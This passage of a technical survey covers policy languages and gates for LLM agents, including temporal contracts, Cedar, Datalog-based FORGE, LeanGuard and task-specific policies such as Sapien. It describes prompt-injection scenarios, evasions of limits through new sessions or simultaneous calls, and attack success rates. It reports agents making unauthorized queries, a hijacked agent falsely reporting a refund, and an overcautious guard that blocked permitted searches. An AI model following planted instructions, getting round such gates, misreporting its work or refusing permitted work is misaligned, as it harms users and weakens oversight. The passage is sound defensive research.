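R4 as written blames the agent for every missing email, even if the mail server was down all afternoon. Xiao and colleagues deal with such cases by borrowing assume-guarantee contracts from the design of physical systems. A contract of this kind pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee from the agent, and a trace satisfies it if the assumption is false or the guarantee is true. For R4, the pair might be:

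```
assumption:   G ¬mail_error
guarantee:    G (refund → F confirm)
```

The agent determines which tools it calls, with which arguments and how often, while the environment determines the tool results, the user's messages and the permissions. A contract's assumption may contain only predicates that the environment determines. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, translates the assumption and the guarantee into automata. It reports a contract as "idle" if the assumption has permanently failed, "fail" if the guarantee has permanently failed but the assumption has not, and "active" otherwise.

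The assumption can excuse too many violations because it covers the whole trace. After a single mail error at five o'clock, even the refunds that the agent left unconfirmed in the morning no longer count as violations. The result would be worse with R2 if its assumption were that the order service always returns valid data. If the agent tries to refund the wrong card and the service fails an hour later, a live check blocks the refund, but a check of the complete recorded trace finds no violation. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues' proof that live and recorded verdicts agree on safety properties requires the assumption to hold throughout. Their refund example, which requires approval first and caps the amount at $42, uses an assumption that is always true, and a shop would do well to do the same for any rule about money.

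ContrAgent also checks for conflicts by testing whether some trace satisfies all the contracts together. The test catches direct contradictions, but it would miss the conflict between "confirm every refund by email" and "never send email", because a trace without refunds satisfies both.

### Checking before, during and after a run

Checking a rule before the agent runs requires knowing which sequences of calls are possible. Some developers fix these in a workflow graph, whose nodes are model calls, tools and human approvals, and whose arrows show what may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs from four popular agent frameworks and searches them together with a rule's automaton, tracking pairs of a node and an automaton state. For R1, the search would start at the entry node with the automaton in the state "waiting" and follow every arrow. If a shortcut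 leads from "answer delivery question" to "read order", the search reaches "read order" in the state "violated" and prints the path as evidence.

Xavier and colleagues tried this on 18 workflows, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects, such as an email assistant that drafted replies to ordinary messages but had no arrow from the draft to the sending step. Ten had no human approval step, although some of those arguably didn't need one. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so these rates don't measure how common the defects are in practice. The search also found a missing review step that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed.

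Agentproof's search covers every path in the graph, including paths that the agent would never take, so it can raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often it does. If an agent runs in the ordinary loop and can call any tool at any time, its graph allows every order of calls. The search would then report that the agent can break R1, which is true but not very useful. The graph also lacks data, so it can show that a lookup comes first but not that the lookup found the right customer.

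Agentproof's rules enforce less than their notation suggests. The expression `refund -> F confirm` resembles R4, but it only forbids a second refund before the first is confirmed, so a run with one refund and no confirmation email passes. One of the sample policies, `deploy -> F approve`, is meant to require approval for deployments, but it allows the deployment to come first and accepts a single deployment that nobody approves.

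Checking during a run uses the actual arguments and results, and it can prevent harm if the rule fires in time. In the AgentDojo recordings, the five generic rules fired before the last harmful call in 52% of the 1,931 successful attacks, fired at that call in 18%, and did not fire in 30%. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. It raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent correctly left undone from 32% to 98%, and success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%.

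Checking a run after it ends cannot prevent violations, but it shows whether the run satisfied R4 and can expose gaps in the policy. ContrAgent's rules for the same seven domains caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded runs known to be unsafe. Correcting the most influential predicate by hand raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to rules missing from the library.

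## Policy languages and what each can express

A temporal formula specifies the order of calls, but a working policy must also define its predicates, the data they read and what happens when a call breaks a rule. Policy languages combine these parts. AgentSpec, Cedar, FORGE and LeanGuard are meant for developers who write rules once for a whole deployment, while Progent and Sapien policies each cover a single task. The first four differ most in what a rule can depend on. Some rules can depend only on the proposed call, others can also depend on earlier calls, and FORGE's rules can also depend on where a piece of data came from.

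### AgentSpec

A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. R2, which restricts refunds to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card, could look like this:

```
rule @refund_destination
trigger refund
check
    !is_original_method
    !is_own_gift_card
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The rule fires if the agent is about to call `refund` and both lines of the check are true. The language has "not" and an implied "and" between the lines, but no "or" and no operators for time or counting. Everything else goes into the predicates, which are Python functions that receive the user's request and the trace so far. For example, `is_original_method` would look up the order in the shop's database. A predicate can also search the trace for a customer lookup or add up earlier refunds, so AgentSpec can express R1 and R3. The rule would then contain little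 more than a function's name.

There are four enforcement actions. `stop` ends the run, `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead, `invoke_action` carries out a fixed action, and `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it broke and lets it plan again. In a shop, the user is the customer who wants the money, so R2 needs an action other than `user_inspection`. Triggers can also be events in the environment, such as the start of rain, or the end of the task. An end-of-task trigger could catch a missing confirmation email under R4.

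Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agents. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 they did not flag, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the relevant flaw. The other 31 are possible misses, 22 of them in the side-channel vulnerability category. The rules also flagged harmless code, and reviewers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run.

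In the household tests, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With 12 rules it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks by stopping the agent from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. For self-driving cars, six rules prevented violations in all eight test scenarios. Blocking an action is often the wrong response in traffic, so these rules adjust the driving instead. For example, one rule sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 meters.

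Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they later tested the rules on. The high scores are therefore good evidence that AgentSpec can express such rules, but weak evidence that a developer would think of the right ones in advance.

### Cedar

Cedar is an access-control language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It treats each call as a request with a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which holds further data such as the call's arguments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. With shortened names, the rule is:

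```
permit (
    principal is OAuthUser,
    action == Action::"process_refund",
    resource == Gateway::"refunds"
)
when {
    principal.hasTag("username") &&
    principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
    context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The rule doesn't quite match its description, because it refuses a refund of exactly $500.

Cedar denies every request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides all permits. The language has no loops, so every evaluation ends. Before a set of rules is used, Cedar's tools can check it for misspelled fields, contradictions and rules that can never apply.

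These advantages depend on Cedar evaluating each request separately. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generate Cedar rules from written documents. They describe the language as stateless by design and list rules about the order of actions among its limitations. Cedar can express R2 if the application sends the order's record with the request. For R1, the application would have to record that it has identified the customer and pass that to Cedar. Mondl and colleagues' policy for a medical agent includes a rule that the agent must already have retrieved the patient's record, which works only if the software around Cedar tracks retrievals.

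### FORGE

FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps the history itself. (Papers that cite an earlier version call it PCAS.) Its policies are in Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction, then opens a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Three rules, together with a similar pair for `HasSecret`, block the email:

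```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule marks untrusted input, such as the vendor's document, as tainted. The second rule passes the mark on to anything that depends on a tainted event. This rule is recursive, so the mark spreads over any number of steps, including from one agent to another. The third rule denies an outside email that carries both marks.

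FORGE gets its `DependsOn` facts from a graph of all messages, calls and results. The graph links each model reply to every message in the model's context, since there is no reliable way to tell which of them influenced it. Within a single conversation, one untrusted document therefore taints everything after it, and "depends on" means little more than "came later". The graph is more informative when several agents work in separate contexts.

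The researchers tested such a case on MALADE, a group of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. Only one agent may query the US drug regulator's database, and it needs a supervisor's approval in each session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, because an approval from another session is not among the events the new query depends on. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

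A second experiment used AgentDojo and GPT-4o to compare two policies on the same gate. In all three conditions below, the application repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| No consequential call after untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules on the origin of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

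The stricter policy also limits where confidential data may go. The more detailed one can allow a payment after the agent has read a suspicious web page if the user asked for the payment and the payee came from the user or a trusted record. Letting the policy refer to single arguments nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, and attacks remained almost as rare. The agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without a policy.

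A FORGE rule can also call a language-model judge. In one demonstration, a manager's agent asks an employee's personal agent when the employee is free. The function `llm_check` uses a language model to check whether the reply gives reasons for his absence, and the gate blocks a first answer that mentions a doctor's appointment. R5, the ban on private data in outside email, could use the same function. Datalog facts are only true or false, so 55% confidence in a leak has the same effect as 99% confidence once both pass the threshold.

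### The refund limit in Cedar and Datalog

In Cedar, R3, the limit of $200 per customer per day, is a short rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.refunded_today + context.input.amount > 200 };
```

Cedar itself only adds two numbers and compares the result with 200. The application has to find the order's owner, total that customer's refunds since midnight and supply the result as `refunded_today`. *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, a blog post by the consultancy Classmethod, describes an application that similarly supplies the number of calls so far and the hour of the day. Ordinary Cedar rules can't use such data in AgentCore, AWS's managed service for agents, because according to AWS they can read only the call's own arguments from the context.

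In FORGE's Datalog, the policy computes the total:

```
RefundToday(e, c, x) :-
    ToolResult(e, "refund", args),
    c = owner(argument(args, "order_id")),
    x = argument(args, "amount"),
    date_of(e) = today().

Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a), is_tool(a, "refund"),
    c = owner(tool_arg(a, "order_id")),
    total = sum x : { RefundToday(_, c, x) },
    total + tool_arg(a, "amount") > 200.
```

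The first rule lists today's refunds with the customer `c` and the amount `x`. The second adds up the refunds for the customer requesting a new one and denies the request if it would push the total over the limit. Each entry in the list also has to include the event `e`, because otherwise Datalog would treat two $90 refunds to the same customer as one fact and count $90 instead of $180.

This version also needs outside help. FORGE has no built-in notion of time, so the shop must provide `date_of` and `today`. It must also provide `owner`, which queries its database. The event graph covers only one session, so refunds from earlier conversations have to come from the database. A refund enters the list only after the tool has returned a result, so two simultaneous refunds can both pass.

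AWS has extended Cedar with a language called Dogwood, which automates much of this bookkeeping. According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, Dogwood turns a condition about the past into a field of Cedar's context and fills it from recorded events before Cedar decides. In effect, it computes `refunded_today` for the developer. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that totals an agent's transfers over the past 24 hours. A version for R3 would be slightly stricter than a limit per calendar day, because the 24-hour window moves with the clock.

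Whoever writes a Dogwood rule has to choose which events to add up. If the rule adds up completed transfers, several simultaneous transfers can get past it, as in the FORGE version. Adding up requests avoids this problem because the total then includes the transfer under review and those still in progress. However, a refund that the gate allows but the payment company rejects then also uses up part of the customer's $200.

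Dogwood's memory also ends with the session. The calling software chooses the session ID, and AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit by starting a new session. A shop could avoid this by using one session per customer, but then yesterday's identification might satisfy R1 today unless R1 has a short time window.

### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their gate, LeanGuard, has three kinds of rules. A permit authorizes a class of calls, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules a call out. The gate allows a call if

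(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produced an error).

The last condition prevents a common mistake. For example, a policy may require that the customer is not on the fraud list. If the list fails to load and the program treats this as "not found", every customer meets the requirement. LeanGuard keeps errors separate from "false" and denies the call when one occurs.

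Rules can refer to the past with three operators. `PREVIOUS` concerns the preceding event, `ONCE` any earlier event, and `SINCE` a condition that has held continuously since some event. Each can have a time limit and can be restricted to events about the same user, conversation or resource. R1 becomes a rule that every order lookup must satisfy `ONCE identify`, restricted to the customer who owns the order. A predicate can be any Lean function over the history, which allows rules about running totals, such as R3.

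LeanGuard also handles refunds that are still in progress. It records a reservation before the tool runs, and if the outcome remains unknown, it keeps the reservation and any quota the call used. If a second refund arrives in the meantime, the total it counts against already includes the first.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program that evaluates the rules always agrees with a separate definition of their meaning in temporal logic. The proof rules out bugs in how the gate evaluates rules, but a rule could still misstate the manual, or the data about what the customer agreed to could be false.

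In VeriGuard, a 2025 system from Google researchers, a language model writes the policy as program code, along with the conditions the code should meet. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets those conditions before the agent uses it. Someone still has to make sure that the conditions are the right ones.

The main trial of LeanGuard used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks and five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In 1,390 runs without LeanGuard, at least 33 calls that violated the policy took effect. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not reconstruct whether the customer had agreed to a change, and in the guarded runs LeanGuard often refused calls because this confirmation was missing. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran, as the design guarantees.

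Task success was 72.7% without the LeanGuard gate, 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be chance (p = 0.21), but it combines a 7.9-point drop in retail with gains in the other two domains. Part of the retail drop may come from a rule that is stricter than the benchmark's manual; 158 of the blocked calls broke that rule.

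Because the policy is a Lean program, Lean can also search for a nearby call that the policy would allow. The developer defines which edits preserve the user's intent. The search tries up to 32 candidates and returns the first one it can prove the gate would accept. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent asks for 70 more, the search might propose 40.

Sankar and colleagues ran this search afterwards on 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument and found a provably acceptable call for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases the repair sent a refund to the order's original payment method, as R2 requires. However, a permitted call may not be the one the customer wants. The simulated customer in Kamath and colleagues' test, who insisted on PayPal, might have preferred keeping her purchase to getting a refund on her credit card. No agent has received these repairs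 during a run, so their effect on finished tasks is unknown.

LeanGuard checks only tool calls, but an agent can also cause harm without calling a tool. On another benchmark, Sankar and colleagues isolated attacks that succeed through the text of the agent's reply, such as a reply that misstates a company's rules. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

### Where the gate consults the policy

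In 2026, Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, which standardizes the points in the agent loop at which an application consults its policy. There are eight:

- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when the user's input arrives
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call
- before the final reply goes out

The check on the final reply could catch attacks like those that got past LeanGuard, if the policy has a judge that can recognize them. The check after a tool call can hold back a suspicious document before the model reads it.

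At each point, the application passes in a snapshot, a structured record of the current situation. Classifiers or judges can add their findings to it. A policy engine then applies the rules, typically written in Rego, a general-purpose policy language, and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. Developers currently have to rewrite a policy for every agent framework they use. Under the specification, the same configuration file and rules give the same verdict in Python and JavaScript programs, provided both pass in the same snapshot.

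Under that condition, each check is independent, so the application has to include in the snapshot any information about earlier calls, approvals or totals that the policy depends on. Two shops could therefore use identical files for R3 but enforce different limits, if one shop's snapshot totals the day's refunds and the other's totals only the refunds since the conversation began.

### The price of expressiveness

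Policies take more effort to write in richer languages. LeanGuard's 17 retail rules fill 97 lines of Lean, but its 14 airline rules take 288. Small choices also have large effects. In Dogwood, a spending limit should count requests, as in R3, but a waiting period between transfers has to count completed transfers. If it counted requests, it would match the transfer under review and block every transfer. Cedar's smaller vocabulary leaves less room for such mistakes, though the $500 example shows that a person can get even a single comparison wrong.

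A short rule can be hard to review because the code that implements it is hidden from the reader. A shop manager can read `!is_original_method` in AgentSpec and approve it without noticing that the Python function behind it compares the wrong field. For coding agents, a predicate may search a program's text for a command such as `rm`, but a program can avoid a match by deleting files another way. Tether avoids this problem by checking what a command does.

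The main drawback of a more expressive policy language is that its policies are harder to analyze automatically. Cedar's tools can look for contradictions before deployment. Similar analyses exist for Datalog, but they can be incomplete when rules are recursive, and for some classes of policies no general algorithm exists. Lean lets an author prove almost any true statement about a policy, but someone has to find the proof. For arbitrary Python, developers mostly rely on tests.

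Speed matters much less, since a typical run lasts many seconds. FORGE's median decision took under a millisecond in its customer-service tests, and AgentSpec's predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds. A shop would probably do well to keep R2 in a simple language that its staff can read and a program can analyze, and to use a richer one only for rules about history or the origin of data.

In the table, "application" means that the language can use the information only if the surrounding software supplies it.

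| | Memory of past calls | Data across calls | Counting | Recursion | Several agents | Outside judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | in Python | in Python | in Python | in Python | not built in | in Python |
| Cedar | application | application | application | only for nested groups | as separate principals | application |
| Dogwood | within a session | by matching fields | within a session | no | by caller, within a session | AWS's content filters |
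| FORGE | yes | yes, by origin | yes, but no clock | yes | yes | yes, inside a rule |
| LeanGuard | yes | yes, by user or resource | in Lean | in Lean | not tested | application |

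## Policies written for one open-ended task

The shop's agent has one job, so its owner can write R1 to R5 once and apply them to every conversation. A general-purpose assistant, such as Meta's Muse or the open-source OpenClaw, does whatever its user asks, so whether a tool call is acceptable depends on the request. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool called `send_money`. The assistant has to call it if the user wants to refund the person who sent her money last week. If she wants a summary of her inbox, the same call is theft, perhaps prompted by an instruction hidden in an email. A fixed policy must either permit the call for both requests or forbid it for both. Phone apps avoid this problem because their developers know what the apps do and can list the permissions in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that no developer does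 this for an agent's task, which the user describes in ordinary language.

A language model, the generator, writes a task-specific policy from the user's request, and an ordinary gate enforces it until the task ends. The generator is also a language model, like the agent it restricts, but in the basic design it writes the policy before the agent has read any outside data. It sees only the request, the tools' documentation and sometimes a few facts that the developer trusts, so an attacker who plants an instruction in an email cannot reach it. The gate does use outside data, for instance when it compares a payment with a list of transactions, but this data can only affect whether a test passes, not what the test checks.

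### Rules on single calls

The simplest task-specific policy is a list of allowed tools. Conseca, a system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), goes a little further. For each tool, its generator decides whether the task needs it, restricts its arguments with text patterns and gives a reason that a person can check. In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy permits `send_email` only when Alice is the sender, the recipient has a work address and the subject line contains "urgent", and it forbids `delete_email`. The subject-line rule is a bad guess, since a reply to an urgent email titled "Server down" would normally keep that title and be blocked.

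Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. Under a fixed policy that forbade all changes to files and mail, it completed none. The researchers also planted an email with instructions for the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it.

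Conseca writes its policy once, so the policy cannot use anything the agent learns later. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the generator rewrite the rules as results arrive. In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that she has received by email:

1. The initial policy permits only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, sent to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. The generator proposes to allow the tools for reading emails and sending Slack messages.
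3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the generator restricts Slack messages to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted order to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the generator falls for it, it proposes to allow `send_email`.

The generator now reads outside data, so Progent needs another safeguard. A logic solver checks whether the new policy P′ allows only calls that the old policy P already allowed, or A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls P allows. If so, the update takes effect at once, as with the restriction to one Slack name. Otherwise it needs approval. This check doesn't determine whom a new permission serves, so the approver has to recognize that the Slack tool serves the user and the email tool serves the attacker.

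On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and generator, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent. The initial policy alone reduced this to 2.5%, and updating it reduced the rate to 1.0%. Progent approved every expansion automatically in that last test, so the 1.0% result depended on the generator's judgment rather than the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which seems tolerable.

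Progent also lets an organization add fixed rules that apply before the generated ones, so a generated rule cannot permit what a fixed rule forbids. However, each rule checks only one call at a time. Shi and colleagues consider policy updates unnecessary after calls such as sending an email, so a policy that permits one email to Bob also permits a hundred.

### A policy with memory

Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built, describes whole sequences of calls. Its policies are regular expressions, a notation that programmers normally use for patterns in text, with some additions:

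```
a . b     first a, then b
a + b     either a or b
a*        a any number of times
a || b    both, with their steps interleaved in any order
a@x       a, with its arguments and result saved as x
```

The gate permits a call if the trace so far, with the call added, is the beginning of some sequence that the expression describes. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy could be:

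```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(paid_me_last_week),
           amount    = PREDICATE(received_last_week))
```

The generator also writes the two predicates, as short Python functions. The function `paid_me_last_week` searches the saved history for a payment from the proposed recipient during the past week, and `received_last_week` searches it for a payment of the proposed amount. Suppose the only such payment is $50 from Dana. The gate then treats the agent's possible calls as follows:

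| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| send Dana $50 before listing transactions | block | the listing must come first |
| send $50 to an account named in a planted message | block | its owner sent nothing last week |
| send Dana $500 | block | no payment of $500 arrived |
| send Dana $50 | allow | both predicates hold |
| send Dana another $50 | block | the expression contains one payment |

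A list of allowed tools would have to include `send_money` and would permit all five calls.

The policy above still has a gap because each predicate checks only its own argument. An attacker who sent the user $1 last week would also count as a sender, and $50 is an amount she received, so a hijacked agent could send Dana's $50 to the attacker. The generator could close the gap by making both predicates fail unless exactly one payment arrived last week. This would also block the refund if two people had paid her, which is reasonable because "the person who sent me money" would then be ambiguous.

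Requests with several parts make the trace itself ambiguous. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' examples, the agent has to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and answer a question from Bob. The policy joins the two parts with `||`, and each part begins with an email search whose wording the policy leaves open. When the agent searches for "Bob", the gate cannot yet know which part the search belongs to. If it assigned the search to the invoice, it would later block the correct forwarding. Sapien's automaton therefore keeps every possible reading, each with its own state and its own saved values:

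| Call | Readings that remain |
|---|---|
| search for "Bob" | the search was for the invoice, or for Bob's question |
| search for "Acme" | invoice first and question second, or the reverse |
| forward message 9 | question first, invoice second |
| reply to message 7 | question first, invoice second |

Message 9 is an Acme invoice from the second search, so forwarding it fits only one reading, and the gate drops the other. The gate blocks a call only if no remaining reading permits it.

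### Requests that resist a precise policy

Some requests don't reveal which tools they need. For "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", Sapien's initial policy permits one call and leaves a hole:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

Once the page has arrived, `gen_todo` turns its text into a new request, and the generator fills the hole with a policy for that request. The generator therefore does read a web page. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to the page, just as if she had pasted its text into her request. This argument is fair if only she can edit the page. On a shared page, anyone who adds a line can command the agent without disguising the line. Progent can be safer in this case because it can ask a person to approve the new permissions.

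Leaving a hole in the policy does have an advantage over guessing in advance. In one AgentDojo task, a to-do list arrives by email and asks for a reply. A generator that wrote only a list of tools withheld `send_email` as too risky, and the task failed. Sapien waited for the to-do list and then allowed an email only to the person who sent it.

"Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice" poses another difficulty because code cannot decide whether the summary is faithful, though it can make the agent read the file first and send one email, only to Alice. Sapien leaves the question of faithfulness to a judge, which sees only the file and the proposed email. Text in the file may make the judge approve a bad summary, but the other restrictions still hold, so the worst result is a bad email to Alice. That email can still do real damage. For example, one hostile goal in Sapien's evaluation was to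 change a job candidate's rejection into a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback.

Sapien does not clarify vague requests, so "Handle my inbox" produces a broad policy. If the inbox contains emails from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, even if one is an attacker who chose the name for this purpose. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that requests are unambiguous. In its system, PAuth, each online service works out exactly which call a request implies. If a user asks to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, and the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment to Citi of $100 but not $101. In testing, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. For ambiguous requests, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent read its interpretation back to the user,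 which would probably help Sapien too.

### What a hijacked agent could still do

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model served as both agent and generator. On AgentDojo's 97 short tasks, the agents completed 1 to 5 fewer tasks with Sapien than without a policy, depending on the model. With a generated list of tools, they completed 0 to 2 fewer. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. On this benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash with Sapien came within 4% of its success rate without a policy. On a random sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without it.

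Most of the lost tasks failed because the generator guessed wrong about data it could not see. In one case, it required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agents usually recovered from a refusal, and 84% of blocked actions led to a solution within one retry. Recovery was rarer on AgentDojo, where 11 of the 20 runs with a refusal failed and the blocked call was often the only way to finish the task.

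The security test assumes that the attacker already controls the agent completely, that every judge answers "yes", and that any hole filled from text the attacker can influence permits everything. The result therefore does not depend on how well a model resists planted instructions. The researchers asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieves a given hostile goal. They checked whether the policy forbade a tool the attack needed, replayed known attacks, had another agent search for a sequence the policy allowed, and decided the remaining cases by hand. The table shows the share of hostile goals that each kind of policy ruled out, for 949 pairs of task and goal on AgentDojo and 40 on the Toolathlon sample.

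| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, tool list | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's tool lists ruled out 32.4% of all 212 Toolathlon pairs, and its Sapien policies ruled out 64.6%. Tool lists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon goals themselves and aimed them at the task's own tools, and a tool list is nearly useless against such goals.

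These percentages are not comparable with Progent's, because Progent's 1.0% is the share of attacks that worked on a particular agent, while Sapien's figures describe what would be possible if every attack took over the agent. The comparison with tool lists also does not show how much the memory adds. The lists do not restrict arguments, so they are weaker than Conseca's actual policies, and some of Sapien's lead must come from ordinary limits on arguments. A test against Progent's rules under the same assumptions would show this.

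More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on the meaning of content, as with the false interview summary. On Toolathlon, most of the rest exploited policies that were looser than necessary, such as those that named a GitHub repository but not the file the agent was supposed to change.

Other studies also find that models write good but imperfect policies. In *ceLLMate* (2025), a study of browser agents, leading models chose the right rules for a task from an existing set more than 94% of the time. Their mistakes included both missing and excessive permissions. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) tested policies from three recent models on AgentDojo against an attacker that could refine each planted instruction across 100 attempts. The attacker got past these policies in about 10% of banking scenarios, but never in the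 other three areas. It never got past policies that people had revised over several rounds. The models had not seen the planted instructions when they wrote the policies, so some banking policies probably allowed too much.

Tasks also take longer with Sapien. Writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, and accounted for about two thirds of the total time. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it, even though the agents often needed fewer steps. Tiffany and colleagues think the policy also serves as a plan, since the agent can read it.

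### Why Sapien cannot guarantee progress

Sapien accepts the beginning of any permitted sequence, so every Sapien policy is a safety property. In the refund policy, the dot between `list_transactions` and `send_money` allows a payment after the listing but doesn't require one. An agent that lists the transactions and then stops has obeyed the policy, even though Dana never gets her $50.

An attacker can exploit this without causing a forbidden call. A planted message might lead the agent to tell the user that the refund has already gone out. Sapien checks only tool calls, so it would not stop this false report.

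MENTOR treats ending the job as a call that the gate can block. Sapien could do the same, since its automaton already tracks how much of a sequence is complete. The gate would then stop the agent from finishing before paying Dana, but it couldn't make the agent pay her. This change would also make the generator's mistakes more harmful. In the case of the misnamed London hotel, the gate would block both the booking and the agent's attempt to give up.

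## Blocking, advice and repair when a call breaks a rule

A gate that only refuses calls can leave an agent stuck. In one test in *MENTOR*, an agent had to book an economy flight from Raleigh to Boise, supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's conduct against rules in English. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including flight searches, on the grounds that the user had not confirmed them. The manual requires confirmation only for calls that change the booking database. The agent kept repeating the same three searches until it ran out of calls.

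Correct refusals can have the same effect. In another task, the user asked for business class on a short flight, which the manual allows only for urgent business. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy, and in 5 runs the agent booked nothing.

### Five responses to a forbidden call

Suppose the shop's agent tries to refund a credit-card purchase to PayPal, which breaks R2. The software around the model can respond in five ways:

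| Response | Effect on the PayPal refund | Needed from the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The conversation ends or goes to a human | Nothing |
| Refuse the call | The agent gets an error and picks its next call | Ordinary tool calling |
| Refuse and explain | The error names R2 and may suggest the credit card | Ordinary tool calling |
| Substitute a permitted call | The money goes to the credit card | Ordinary tool calling |
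| Prevent the call | The model cannot write the PayPal identifier | Control over each token as the model writes it |

Prevention requires reading and changing the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). According to Kamath and colleagues, commercial providers don't expose these probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In practice, prevention therefore needs an open-weight model, which developers can run on their own machines. Grammar-constrained decoding, a weaker technique, only forces calls into the right format. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that a well-formed call can still name the wrong tool or contain a wrong argument.

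*AgentLTL* compared stopping the run with explaining the violation on seven models. One setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For four models, this gave the lowest compliance of all the settings, including no enforcement, because the agent could no longer recover. Another setting blocked the call with a warning, and compliance rose for five models. But the call went through if the agent repeated it unchanged, so the warning was only advice. For example, a PayPal refund blocked under R2 would have gone through on the second attempt.

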